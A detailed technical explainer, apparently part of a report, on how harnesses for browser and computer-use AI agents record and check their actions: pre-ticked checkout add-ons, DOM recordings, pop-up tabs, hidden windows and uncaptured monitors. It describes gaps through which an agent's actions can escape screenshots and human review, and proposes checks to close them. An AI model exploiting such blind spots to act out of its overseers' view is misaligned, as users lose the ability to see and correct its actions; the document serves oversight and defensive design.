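| 3,700 pixels | Total before tax and delivery | $68.99 | $68.99 | $8.99 too much |

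The harness notifies the user that the shop has added an $8.99 protection plan and signed them up for marketing emails, and offers to remove both. The user agrees, so the harness clears both boxes and reads the page again. The total is $60, and the harness lets the click go through.

If the user had said "and nothing else", the harness could have cleared both boxes without asking. It needs to ask only when the instructions are ambiguous. For example, someone who asked for "headphones with some kind of cover" might want the plan.

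The rule flags any box that the shop ticked and nobody has touched since, which catches the plan. Code can apply this rule without judging whether the plan is a good idea. This matters because, in some of the experiments on dark patterns, agents noticed a ticked box and left it alone, and in one case the agent treated it as a step that was already done. In the earlier formula, listing the box ensures it passes the first stage (d), the rule replaces the agent's noticing (n), and the user's answer replaces the agent's decision to clear the box (r). Step 4 still needs the model, because code alone can't tell that standard delivery is necessary and a protection plan isn't.

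Playwright already has features that are useful for such a check. Its `trial` option tests whether a control is ready without using it, so the harness can run the check after that test and before the real click. Its `uncheck` action clears a box and raises an error if the box isn't clear afterwards, so the order would stop if a shop immediately ticked the box again.

A newer Playwright option, `scroll: "none"`, makes an action fail if its target isn't already in the viewport. An agent at the top of the page would then have to scroll down to an off-screen "Place order" button before pressing it, but it could still jump straight there and miss everything in between.

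OpenAI's advice fits this timing. It recommends that the agent do as much safe work as possible, then ask the user immediately before the risky action, and it lists financial transactions among the actions that always need confirmation at that point. It also says the message should explain the action and the risk. An agent can follow that advice and still only ask, "Place the order for $68.99?" If the question also names the plan, the user doesn't have to work it out from the total.

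The check has weak points too:

- **Recognising the submitting action.** Pressing Enter in a text field can send a form, and many shops use ordinary buttons that run a script. The harness needs to look for labels such as "Pay", "Subscribe" and "Accept" as well as standard submit buttons, and an unusual label could slip through. If the model clicks by coordinates, the harness must first work out which element is at that point.
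- **Extras without a control.** If a shop adds an item to the cart silently, as in *TrickyArena*, there is no box to list, so only the price lines can reveal it. If the price lines use a vague name such as "Packaging", someone still has to ask what it is.
- **Custom switches.** Some sites draw their own toggles from plain page elements. Unless the site's developers marked the toggle as a checkbox, the harness won't recognise it as one.
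- **Pages that send data early.** Some sites save each change as soon as the visitor makes it. OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, so the harness has to ask about personal details before typing, well ahead of the final button.
- **Costs that aren't on the page.** If a free trial renews at $15 a month and the page mentions this only behind a link, neither the controls nor the price lines will contain it.

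The harness could also ask for approval too often. A checkout may have a dozen defaults, such as country, currency, delivery speed and packaging, and users who have to approve each one will soon approve everything without reading. It would make sense to ask only about defaults that cost money, accept terms or share personal data, and to combine them in one question. OpenAI likewise suggests grouping well-defined risky actions that are about to happen.

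None of the dark-pattern experiments covered earlier tested a check like this. Cuvin and colleagues warned some agents about a specific type of pattern, but even those agents could still go ahead. A harness that holds the click would take that choice away from the agent, but its success would depend on how completely it listed the page's contents and how well users answered.

### Recording the page instead of photographing it

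Unlike screenshots, which store pixels, replay tools store the DOM and rebuild the page from it later, so a reviewer can scroll to parts that the agent never displayed.

rrweb, an open-source library whose name is short for "record and replay the web", starts by saving a copy of the whole DOM. It then logs each change with a timestamp, along with mouse movements, scrolling, typing and ticks. A player rebuilds the page and runs the changes in order, rather like a video, but the reviewer can stop it and inspect any element. Playwright's tracing feature works action by action. It saves a copy of the DOM before and after each one, together with the browser's network requests and a strip of screenshots.

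For the headphones purchase, either recording would normally contain the protection plan at 2,400 pixels, even if the agent took one screenshot at the top and jumped to the button. The reviewer could read the label, see that the box was ticked, and check that no event between the page loading and the click had changed it. Because the recording includes scroll positions, the reviewer could also work out which parts of the page had been in the viewport.

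These tools have to save whether each checkbox is ticked separately from the page's HTML, which gives the box's initial state, not its current one. If an agent clears a box and the harness saves only the HTML, the saved copy can still show the box as ticked. rrweb and Playwright both record the current state.

A recording can include text that no screenshot would show, such as the full contents of a scrolling box of terms. It can also include the text of a collapsed section if the site had already sent it. If the site fetches that text only after a click, a recording made without the click won't have it.

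The rebuilt page can differ from the original in other ways. Unless the recorder also saved the images and fonts, the player may have to fetch them from the shop, which may have changed or deleted them. Canvas drawings and frames from other websites are missing without extra settings. To capture a single moment, it is simpler to have Chromium save the page as one MHTML file, which includes embedded frames, images and styles. A file saved just before the agent clicks "Place order" would preserve the page's content and design, but the harness should store the form state with it.

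### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the methods on a 4,500-pixel checkout page. Token counts are rough and cover only what the model reads.

| Method | What it can miss | Cost | Privacy | Use as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-page screenshot | Inner scrolling boxes, collapsed sections, late images | About 7,600 tokens, or none if only saved | Shows personal details unless masked | Shows how prominent a notice was |
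| Page structure | Canvas, text in pictures, some frames | Usually below one screenshot on a simple page, up to about 12,500 tokens | Sends page text to the model provider | Shows wording and ticks, but not appearance |
| Form-state check | Custom switches, costs not on the page | Small, if the model sees only the doubtful entries | Can mostly stay on the developer's machine | Shows what the browser was about to send |
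| DOM recording | Some canvas drawings and frames | Storage, but no tokens | Saves what the agent typed unless masked | Rebuilds the whole page, with possible differences |

The form-state check is the best of these methods for preventing an unwanted purchase, because it is the only one that compares the page with the instruction and the only one that can stop the click. The others depend on the agent or a reviewer seeing the box and treating it as a problem.

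For evidence, it is better to combine them. A list that contains "protection_plan: ticked" proves little about whether the shop gave reasonable notice. A court would need an image to judge the size of the text, its colour and its distance from the button. A full-page screenshot shows all of this, and the viewport screenshots show what the agent had in view. Saving everything adds little overhead if the harness does it only before the agent submits, perhaps once or twice in a session.

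The most direct record of the purchase is the request the browser sends when the order goes through. Anthropic's browser tool has an optional action for reading network activity, which reports each request's address, method, status and timing, but not the data inside. An order that included "protection_plan=on" would look the same as one without it, unless the shop put the form's values in the address. The developer would have to log the contents separately.

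All of these records contain personal information, and the request contains the most. Playwright can cover chosen elements with a solid pink box in a screenshot, so the harness can hide an address or card number and leave the protection plan visible. rrweb can mask what people type. With Anthropic's tool, any screenshot or page text that the harness returns to the model is sent to Anthropic and falls under its data retention rules. A form-state check that runs locally and sends the model only "protection plan, $8.99, ticked by the shop" exposes much less personal information.

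A log of commands can be misleading about who ticked a box. When a script tells Playwright to tick a checkbox that is already ticked, Playwright returns immediately without clicking. If a shop had already ticked "I accept the terms", the log would still show a command to tick it, and the shop could present that command as the customer's affirmative act. The harness should therefore record the state of each box before the command as well as after it.

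## Tabs and pop-up windows that open out of view

The methods above record one page at a time, so if a click on the payment page opens a second page, a full-page image of the first won't show the second. Shops often use separate pages for important steps, such as signing in, paying through another company or showing the terms.

### How a click creates a second page

A link can open in a new tab, and a script on a page can open a tab or a small pop-up window. The agent can also open a link in a new tab on purpose, for example with Ctrl+click, which OpenAI's integration recipes mention as an action the model can request. Each of these opens a second page and leaves the original open. The pop-up ads in *SusBench*, by contrast, were part of the page itself and appeared in ordinary screenshots.

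The browser usually brings a new page to the front after an ordinary click and leaves it in the background after a Ctrl+click. This matters less to a harness than to a person, because a harness can work on a page that isn't in front. According to Playwright's *Pages*, each tab or pop-up window has its own page object and behaves as if it had focus, even when it isn't in front. A script acts on whichever page object it holds, according to Hyperping's *New Tabs, Popups, and Dialogs in Playwright*. So the harness may keep clicking on and taking screenshots of the first page while a new window is in front of it.

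Suppose the payment page for the headphones has a "Pay with wallet" button that opens a small window from a payment company. The window shows the $60 total, a sentence allowing the company to charge the same card for future orders, and an "Agree and pay" button. Pressing that button closes the window and changes the shop's page to the thank-you page. The terms about future orders appear only in the small window, so the screenshots include them only if the harness captures that window while it is open.

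### What harnesses do with a new page

The table shows what the images would contain under four policies.

| Policy | After "Pay with wallet" | After "Agree and pay" |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the first page | The payment page, perhaps unchanged | Usually nothing, because the agent can't reach the button |
| Follow the newest page | The wallet window, or a blank page if the harness captures it too early | The thank-you page, if the harness returns to the shop's tab |
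| Force the link into the same tab | The wallet page in place of the shop's page | Probably an error, or the wallet company's own page |
| List all tabs | The tab the agent chose, with a list of the others | The thank-you page, with one tab left in the list |

If the harness stays on the first page, the agent will often get stuck, which makes the problem obvious. The agent sees that nothing has changed and may click "Pay with wallet" again, opening another window. But the purchase can also go through. The wallet window might close by itself, as sign-in windows often do when the customer has signed in before. The user might step in and finish the payment. A model that writes scripts could operate the wallet window in code and request an image of only the shop's page. In all these cases, the images would go straight from the payment page to the thank-you page, and a reviewer might not realise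 that a window had opened in between.

If the harness always switched to the newest page, its screenshots would show the terms, but it would also switch to an advertisement or a help chat that opened by itself. When the new page closes, the harness has to switch back to a page that is still open, or its next screenshot will fail.

A harness can close the new page and load its address in the original tab, so there is only one page to capture. This works well for a plain page of terms and conditions. But payment and sign-in windows usually need to send a result back to the page that opened them, which they can't do once that page has been replaced.

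Some harnesses close new tabs. An example in the documentation for Stagehand, a library for building browser agents, waits for a pop-up and closes it. Stagehand's Python version used to close new tabs automatically in its code for computer-use models. In a change submitted in July 2025, miguelg719 (2025) removed this behavior, kept both tabs open and made the library's main page object follow the active tab. An agent built on Stagehand could therefore produce different screenshots of the same checkout after an update, even if the developer hadn't changed the agent's own code.

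If a tool lists all open tabs, the model can choose which one to read. The tab tool described in Playwright's *Tabs* returns each tab's number, title and address, and marks the active one. When the model selects a tab, the tool returns a text outline of that page, so an agent could read the wallet terms without a screenshot. OpenClaw gives each tab an ID and has separate actions for listing, opening, focusing and closing tabs.

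### OpenAI's and Google's sample programs

Google's sample code sends every click to the tab it opened at the start, waits for that tab to finish loading, and has no code for handling new tabs. If a link opened a second tab, the model would still receive the old page and address, with no sign that anything had happened. Google also supports computer use in ADK, its kit for building agents. *Gemini API Computer Use tool for ADK* requires the developer to supply the class that operates the computer, so that class determines how new tabs are handled.

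OpenAI's parcel-pickup sample also stays on its first page. This can't cause a problem in the exercise, because the harness allows a left click on only one control, which expands some text. A developer who adapts the sample to a real shop would need to add code to handle new tabs.

OpenAI's visitor-badge sample reports a list of tabs, but the list always has one entry, with the fixed ID "badge" and the status "active". If a developer reused that code on a site that opened a second tab, the list would still have only one entry.

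In OpenAI's JavaScript example for GPT-6 Astra, the model writes scripts, and the harness gives those scripts Playwright's browser, context and page objects. The context is a browsing session that holds all its pages, so a script can use it to find every open tab. The model therefore chooses, in its code, which tabs to inspect and screenshot.

OpenAI's instructions for the browser inside Codex, its coding agent, are more specific. They tell the model to define its tab once and keep using it, and to look up another only when it is deliberately switching. The instructions appear in a session transcript that simonw (2026) published in *Add GitHub code embed*.

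### Anthropic's list of tabs

Anthropic's browser tool has a standard block for reporting tabs, called `browser_state`, which the harness attaches to the result of an action. The block lists every open tab with its ID, title and address, and marks exactly one as active. If the action opened a tab that is still open when the action ends, the block also has a "tab opened" entry for it.

In Anthropic's example, Claude clicks a "Pricing" link that opens a tab it didn't ask for. The harness returns the block with a short text confirming that the click worked. The API turns the block into a few lines of text that list both tabs and identify the one where the click ran. Without the block, Claude would have to ask for a list of tabs to discover the new one.

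This text doesn't include which tab is now active. The harness may have left the new tab active even though the click ran on the old one. Actions use the active tab by default, so if Claude then took a screenshot without naming a tab, it would get the new one. A click by coordinates is riskier, because Claude may have taken the position from an image of the other tab. References to page elements are safer, since each belongs to the tab that produced it. Claude can avoid these errors by naming the tab in every call.

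The block can still miss tabs, or report them late:

- A pop-up that opens and closes during a single action gets no entry, because the block reports only tabs that are still open when the action ends.
- A failed action can't carry the block. A tab that opened during one appears in the list after the next successful action, without a "tab opened" entry.
- A screenshot returned without any text gives Claude no tab information, even if the harness attached the block. Anthropic suggests adding a short line of text to the image.
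- Opening, switching or closing a tab returns the block and no image. An agent could open a terms page, read its text and close it, and leave no picture of it.

The list also omits any tab that the harness fails to track. In *target=_blank popups from pages never appear as tabs/windows in the session*, a bug report about a small browser tool, Caleb describes clicking a link that should have opened a new tab, but the tool's list still showed one tab. When Caleb tried the same page and link with ordinary browser automation software, the number of pages rose from two to three.

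### How pages behave when hidden

A page can behave differently in a background tab than in the front one. Under the HTML standard, every page has a visibility state, either "visible" or "hidden", which its scripts can read, and the browser fires an event when the state changes. A site might use this to pause a video or to refresh its prices when the customer comes back, so bringing a tab to the front for a screenshot can change what it shows.

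To save power, browsers also generally stop running the callbacks that draw animations on hidden pages and limit most timers to about one run per second. After a page has been hidden for five minutes, Chrome can limit some repeating timers to one run per minute, with exceptions such as pages that are playing sound.

These limits could cause trouble in the wallet example. Suppose the shop's page checks every two seconds whether the payment has gone through. If the wallet opened as a full tab and the agent spent ten minutes there, the shop's page might be checking only once a minute by the end. The agent could return to a page that still showed "Waiting for payment" after the wallet had taken the money, and it might pay again if it trusted that screenshot.

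Background tabs can also be hard to capture. Chrome's extension command for capturing the visible tab always captures the one in front, so an extension that uses it while the user reads email would save a picture of the email. Other commands can capture a tab that isn't in front, but the browser may have stopped drawing it. The capture can then take a long time, fail, or return an old picture. According to OpenClaw's documentation, when a capture gets stuck for any reason, the tool blocks further screenshots of that tab until the browser recovers. If it doesn't recover, the agent has to close and reopen the tab.

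Playwright avoids much of this by treating every page as if it were in front. This helps with screenshots, but a site might behave differently in an ordinary browser, which would have suspended the background tab. The harness can save the visibility state with each screenshot so that a reviewer knows whether the browser reported the page as visible.

### Agents working in tabs nobody is watching

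The agent may also work out of the user's view. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes a browser extension that keeps working when the user switches to another tab, as long as Chrome stays open. The extension puts the tabs Claude opens into a separate coloured group, and the user can share other tabs by dragging them into it. It can also notify the user when it finishes a task or needs permission.

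The coloured tab group shows where Claude is working but not what it is doing. In the extension's current version, the side panel starts in a mode that approves actions automatically. Claude reviews each action for safety and asks the user only when something needs their approval. If the user is reading another tab when the notification arrives, they may have only the question to go on unless they open Claude's tab. A question like "Place the order for $68.99?" would then be even less informative than it is for someone watching the page.

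Anthropic's coding agent can use the same extension. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome*, its actions run in a visible window in real time, and it stops at login pages and CAPTCHAs so the user can handle them. Each session has its own tab group. When the user exits, Claude Code closes the group only if all its tabs are empty. When the user clears the conversation with `/clear`, it usually closes the whole group, including open pages, so a user who wants to inspect those pages should do so first.

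Codex, by contrast, hides its browser by default. The instructions in the transcript tell the model to show the browser if the user asked to see a page or watch the work, but not if it is opening pages only to answer a question or check something. The model still has to ask the user before it makes a purchase or submits a form that has an effect outside the browser, naming the exact action, site and data involved. A good description in that request could be more useful than a live view that nobody is watching, but it covers only what the model noticed.

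OpenAI has used a stricter rule in its Atlas browser. At the launch in October 2025, Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, described a "watch mode" for sensitive sites, in which the agent paused if the user moved to another tab. This stops the agent from working in a hidden tab on those sites, but a browser can't tell whether anyone is sitting in front of the screen. In the supervision experiment described earlier, people who had the agent's work in front of them still missed most of the dark patterns.

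### Recording each tab

The harness can close most of these gaps by recording tabs itself, without waiting for the model to ask for a screenshot. Playwright signals when a context gains a new page, whether a link, a script or the agent opened it. The harness should start listening for this signal before the agent's first action, and then:

1. **Log each new page** with an ID, the time, its address and the action that opened it.
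2. **Wait for the page to load, then photograph it.** Hyperping warns that the signal can arrive before the tab has loaded anything, so an immediate capture may be blank.
3. **Photograph it again when its address changes.** A payment window may pass through several pages.
4. **Capture the tab before any submitting action in it.** By the time the browser reports that a page has closed, there is nothing left to photograph.
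5. **Log the closing,** and whether the agent, the site or the harness caused it.
6. **Save a list of open tabs beside every image,** and mark both the active tab and the one in the image.

For the wallet payment, the record would look like this:

| Event | Image | Open tabs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is about to click "Pay with wallet" | Payment page | Shop |
| New page opens | None yet | Shop, blank page |
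| New page loads | Wallet window with its terms | Shop, wallet |
| Agent is about to click "Agree and pay" | Wallet window as the agent left it | Shop, wallet |
| Wallet window closes | Thank-you page | Shop |

A reviewer can see from the second row that a window opened, even if the later captures failed. The harness can also run the form check from the previous section on the wallet window before it allows the "Agree and pay" click.

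Recording on events also produces far fewer images than capturing every tab at every step. In a session with 60 steps and seven open tabs, capturing everything would produce 420 images. If the harness instead took one image per step, plus two for each of the six extra tabs (one when it loads and one when it changes address), it would produce 72.

### What per-tab capture misses and what it collects

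The images still show only the viewport of each tab, so the wallet's terms could be below the visible part of their own small window. A pop-up that opens and closes within a second may leave its address in the log but no screenshot. Playwright can record a video of each page, which might capture some of these pop-ups.

Browser dialogs, the plain boxes with "OK" and "Cancel" buttons that a site's script can open, don't trigger the new-page signal because they aren't pages. Page screenshots also leave them out. Anthropic notes that an open dialog stops Claude's browser commands until the user dismisses it. Playwright dismisses dialogs automatically unless the harness has its own code to handle them. The harness therefore has to log each dialog's text and the answer it gave.

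The harness also can't detect pages that open in a browser session it isn't connected to, or payments that move to a separate app. Finding those would require capturing the operating system's windows.

In a fresh browser session, the tab list shows only the agent's tabs. In the user's own browser, it can reveal private details from tabs the agent never used, such as a hospital appointment, a job application or an email subject line. Claude Code also shares the browser's logins, so the pages it opens may show account details, which is why Anthropic warns users to check its session recordings before sharing them. If the harness uses Anthropic's browser tool, the tab list goes to Anthropic along with the screenshots.

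Under OpenAI's guidance, browsing history is sensitive data. The Codex instructions tell the model to request the user's history only when the task needs it, and only for a limited range of dates. A harness could similarly record only the tabs that the agent opened or the user shared. It could save the number of other tabs without their titles or addresses.

The address of a sign-in window may contain a temporary access code, which anyone who reads the log soon afterwards might be able to use. Anthropic advises developers to strip unwanted parameters from the addresses of downloaded files because those addresses often contain credentials, and the same precaution makes sense for tabs. The company's domain and the page's path would normally be enough to identify the wallet window.

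## Minimized windows, covered windows and other displays

When a payment moves to a separate app, the harness has to capture the operating system's windows, and a desktop screenshot also leaves things out.

### How the system makes a desktop image

Each program draws its own windows. The window system, the part of the operating system that arranges them, combines the visible parts into one image per display, and a screenshot copies that image. Where one window covers another, the screenshot shows only the front one. macOS and Windows usually keep a separate picture of the covered window in memory, but an ordinary screenshot doesn't include it. A minimized window may have no current picture, because its program can stop drawing it. A second monitor has its own image, which the harness has to request separately.

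Developers who run agents on a server usually give them a display with no monitor attached. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reference environments both use Xvfb, a program that draws a Linux desktop into memory. OpenAI's also runs `x11vnc`, which lets a person connect and watch. That person sees the same screen image as the agent, so a covered window stays hidden unless they take control of the mouse and move the window in front of it.

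One Linux machine can run several numbered displays, each a separate desktop with its own windows. OpenAI's sample container uses display 99. If an agent starts a program from the command line on a different display, the window opens on a desktop that the harness's screenshots don't show.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's computer use tool had a `display_number` field that developers set in the request. The August 2026 version rejects requests that include it. None of the tool's 17 actions selects a display, so the harness must do so in its own code. A saved request no longer identifies the display, so the harness should log the display number with each image.

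### Agents on the user's own machine

On a personal computer, the agent shares the desktop with everything else the user has open. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude Cowork, the part of Anthropic's desktop app that carries out office tasks, works in background windows by default on macOS 15 or later. It doesn't take over the pointer or keyboard, and it asks before using the full screen for the first time in a session. Users who prefer that Claude take over the screen can choose "Full control".

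When Claude Code starts controlling a Mac from the command line, it hides the other visible apps and restores them at the end of the turn, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. The user's terminal window stays visible, but Claude Code leaves it out of the screenshots so that Claude never sees its own output. Anthropic's desktop app also hides other windows while Claude works, on both macOS and Windows.

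These images can therefore show fewer windows than the user had open. If a hidden app opens an error message during the task, the message will normally stay hidden too.

On macOS, OpenAI's Codex can see and operate only the apps the user allows, and it can work in the background. A user can also let Codex briefly unlock a locked Mac for a task. Codex then covers every display, so nobody at the machine can watch what it does.

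Codex gained the same ability on Windows in May 2026, but only on the active desktop, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* (2026). Vaughan's *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026) attributes this limit to Codex's reliance on the visible screen. Vaughan expects people to start a task and then follow it from a phone or another computer.

By default, Codex runs commands in its Windows sandbox on a private desktop to isolate them from the user's interface. Windows displays one desktop at a time, so a window that such a command opened would not appear on the monitor or in a screenshot of it.

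Anthropic doesn't explain on its Cowork or command-line page how Claude chooses between two monitors. A user can find out which one Claude sees by putting a distinctive window on each and asking it to describe the screen.

### An installer that no image shows

Suppose the headphones have arrived, and the user asks an agent to install the manufacturer's free companion app. The computer has two monitors, but the harness captures only the left one. When the first installer finishes, it opens a second installer on the right monitor, for a paid sound enhancer. A box for a free trial that renews at $4.99 a month is already ticked. The new window takes keyboard focus, and its default button is "Accept and install".

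| Step | Left monitor, in the saved images | Right monitor, not captured |
|---|---|---|
| Agent clicks "Install" | Progress bar | Nothing |
| First installer finishes | "Setup complete" and a "Finish" button | Second installer, trial box ticked |
| Agent presses Return | "Setup complete", unchanged | Second installer accepts the trial |
| Agent clicks "Finish" | Companion app, connected to the headphones | Progress bar |

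The images show an ordinary finished task, and the log contains a click, a key press and another click. The agent aimed its clicks at positions in the image, but a key press goes to whichever window has keyboard focus, even if that window is on a monitor the agent can't see. Anthropic defines its `type` action as typing "at the current keyboard focus". The only clues in the images are that Return had no visible effect and, perhaps, that the first installer's title bar had turned grey.

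On a single monitor, the second installer could open behind a maximized window. Windows often stops a program from taking keyboard focus while the user is working in another, so pressing Return would probably affect the window in front. Nobody would have accepted the trial, but the offer would still be open behind the companion app. A full-display screenshot might show an extra taskbar button, but Claude Code shrinks a 16-inch MacBook Pro's screenshots from 3456 by 2234 pixels to about 1372 by 887, which can make small labels hard to read.

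Anthropic describes a real case of the same kind in Cowork. If Claude clicks a link in an email app, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never gave Claude permission to use Chrome. Anthropic can't stop the link from opening, but it can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, so the privacy rule keeps the result of the click out of the screenshots.

Ordinary screenshots also can't capture the secure desktop where Windows normally shows administrator prompts. OpenAI doesn't let Codex approve security prompts, so the user would have to answer, and the screenshots would show neither the prompt nor the answer.

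### Capturing windows one at a time

Operating systems also let programs record individual windows, using the separate pictures that the window system keeps. On a Mac, programs usually do this with ScreenCaptureKit, which Apple introduced in 2022. Apple's *Take ScreenCaptureKit to the next level* (2022) describes several filters that a program can choose from.

| Filter | Covered window | Window on another display | New or pop-up window |
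|---|---|---|---|
| One window | Recorded in full | Recorded in full | Left out |
| Chosen windows on one display | Recorded, except behind another chosen window | Left out | Left out |
| Chosen apps on one display | Recorded, except behind another of those apps' windows | Left out | Included if it belongs to a chosen app |
| One display without certain apps | Only the visible part | Left out | Included unless it belongs to an excluded app |

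The single-window filter would have recorded the second installer in full, whether it was on the right monitor or behind the companion app, but only if the harness had detected its window. A recording of the first installer's window would not have included the second installer, nor would a recording of the first installer's app, because the second is a different program.

A single-window recording also leaves out the window's pop-ups. If an app opens a separate "Delete the original file?" dialog, the recording shows the main window but not the dialog. Filtering by app is safer for a task that stays in one program.

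When someone minimizes a window, ScreenCaptureKit pauses its recording of that window until it is restored. If a harness kept saving the last frame during the pause, it would produce a series of identical images, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the program was idle. The harness should log the pause.

The Windows equivalent is Windows.Graphics.Capture, which can record a display or a single application window. It can normally record a covered window, but a minimized one usually sends no new frames. Microsoft's developer guide, *Screen capture*, doesn't discuss either case, so a developer should test both with the programs the agent will use. The `IncludeSecondaryWindows` setting, listed in Microsoft's *GraphicsCaptureSession Class*, includes an app's secondary windows in the capture.

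When a window grows during recording, ScreenCaptureKit shrinks its picture to fit the frame, while Windows.Graphics.Capture cuts off whatever doesn't fit until the recording program sets a new frame size. If an installer expands to show an "Optional offers" panel at the bottom, a Windows.Graphics.Capture recording could miss that panel.

Neither system can record what a program hasn't drawn. Chrome, for example, can treat a completely covered window like a background tab and stop updating it.

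### The permissions a recording needs

On macOS, the user has to grant Screen Recording permission to the program that takes the captures. Anthropic and OpenAI also require the Accessibility permission, which lets the agent click and type. Apple's system picker lets the user choose which windows, apps or displays to share.

A program without permission to capture the screen may get an incomplete image instead of an error. Nonstrict's *A look at ScreenCaptureKit on macOS Sonoma* describes an older macOS screenshot function that returns an image without any windows in this case. A harness that used it could save a whole session of images showing only the wallpaper. Checking that the first image contains at least one expected window would catch this.

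On Windows, the standard way to record the screen opens a system picker, and Windows draws a yellow border around what the program is recording. Since 2019, Microsoft has also let desktop programs specify a window or monitor in code. The border can protect privacy and also show a supervisor at the desk what the recording will miss, such as activity on the right monitor when the border surrounds the left one.

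### Logging a list of windows

The harness can record windows that a screenshot misses by saving a list of all open windows with each screenshot. The list should give each window's program, title, position and display, whether it is in front, covered or minimized, and whether it has the keyboard focus. In the installer example, the list at the second step would show a new window, "Sound Enhancer Setup", on the right monitor with the focus, so a reviewer would know that the Return key press went there.

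Some agent tools already provide part of this. Vaughan describes a community add-on for Codex on Windows with a `list_windows` command and separate commands for capturing the screen and the active window. A Mac tool from Nous Research returns each running app with its number of open windows, but its captures show only an app's frontmost window. If the count is two and the image shows one, there is another window to look for. But the model has to request these lists, and it has little reason to once it has judged the task complete. The harness should generate the list automatically after every action.

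The harness can also compare the list of windows before and after each action and take a separate screenshot of any new one. If a new window is still open when the agent reports that it is done, the harness can show the agent that window and ask what it is. The harness can also hold a key press that is about to go to a window missing from the agent's latest screenshot. That check would have stopped the Return press from accepting the trial.

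The list has to include windows that aren't on the screen. In Apple's code samples, the `onScreenWindowsOnly` setting controls this, and a harness that turned it on would leave out minimized windows.

A list also can't show what a window contains. Many programs draw dialogs inside their main window, so the list doesn't include them as separate windows. Some titles are empty or just "Setup", and operating systems create invisible helper windows that a reviewer has to ignore. As with tabs, windows that open only briefly may not appear in the list unless the harness also listens for the system's notifications of new windows.

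### Storage, reviewing time and other people's messages

Recording everything takes little storage, but reviewing the images is slow. For example, a session might have 60 steps on a computer with two monitors and eight open windows, with three new windows opening during the task. Each image might take up 500 KB and take a reviewer five seconds to check.

| Record | Images | Storage | Reviewing time |
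|---|---|---|---|
| One display at every step | 60 | 30 MB | 5 minutes |
| Both displays at every step | 120 | 60 MB | 10 minutes |
| Each of the eight windows at every step | 480 | 240 MB | 40 minutes |
| One display, a window list, and two images of each new window | 66 | 33 MB | 5.5 minutes |

The lists themselves would add perhaps 100 KB in total. The last method would have caught the second installer with about half a minute of extra reviewing. It would miss a change in a window that was already open and covered, such as a warning in a spreadsheet behind the active window. Recording every window could show that change.

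Small previews are another compromise. Apple's engineers demonstrate a window picker that shows a live preview of every window, each 284 by 182 pixels and updated five times a second. Each preview has about 4% of the pixels of a 1440 by 900 screenshot. A reviewer could see from these previews that an installer had opened, but probably couldn't read its terms.

Privacy is the bigger problem on a personal computer. A whole-display image can include a colleague's message, a medical letter or a bank balance, and Anthropic and OpenAI both advise users to close sensitive apps before the agent starts. Recording every window is more intrusive, because it can capture even windows the user deliberately covered or minimized. Window titles, like tab titles, can also reveal private details.

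OpenAI's Chronicle feature took screenshots to help ChatGPT recall what the user had been working on. Its replacement, Computer History, logs events such as clicks, typing and app switches, according to iGeeksBlog. 9to5Mac reports that these events stay on the Mac for up to 48 hours. Logging events instead of taking screenshots reduces what the product collects about people, but such a log would still miss an installer window that nobody touched.

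Leaving a private app out of the capture is better than blurring it afterwards, because ScreenCaptureKit's exclusion filter keeps the app's windows out of the image file. But the image then shows whatever is behind those windows, so it doesn't match what the user saw on the monitor. The harness should save the names of the excluded apps with the image.

Running the agent on its own virtual machine avoids most of the conflict, because the desktop contains only the programs the task needs and the harness can record all of it without capturing the user's unrelated windows. On a personal computer, the harness could save full details for the apps the user has allowed and only the program name for everything else. A chat window that popped up during the task would then appear in the list, as the second installer did, and the harness could ask the user before taking a screenshot of either one.
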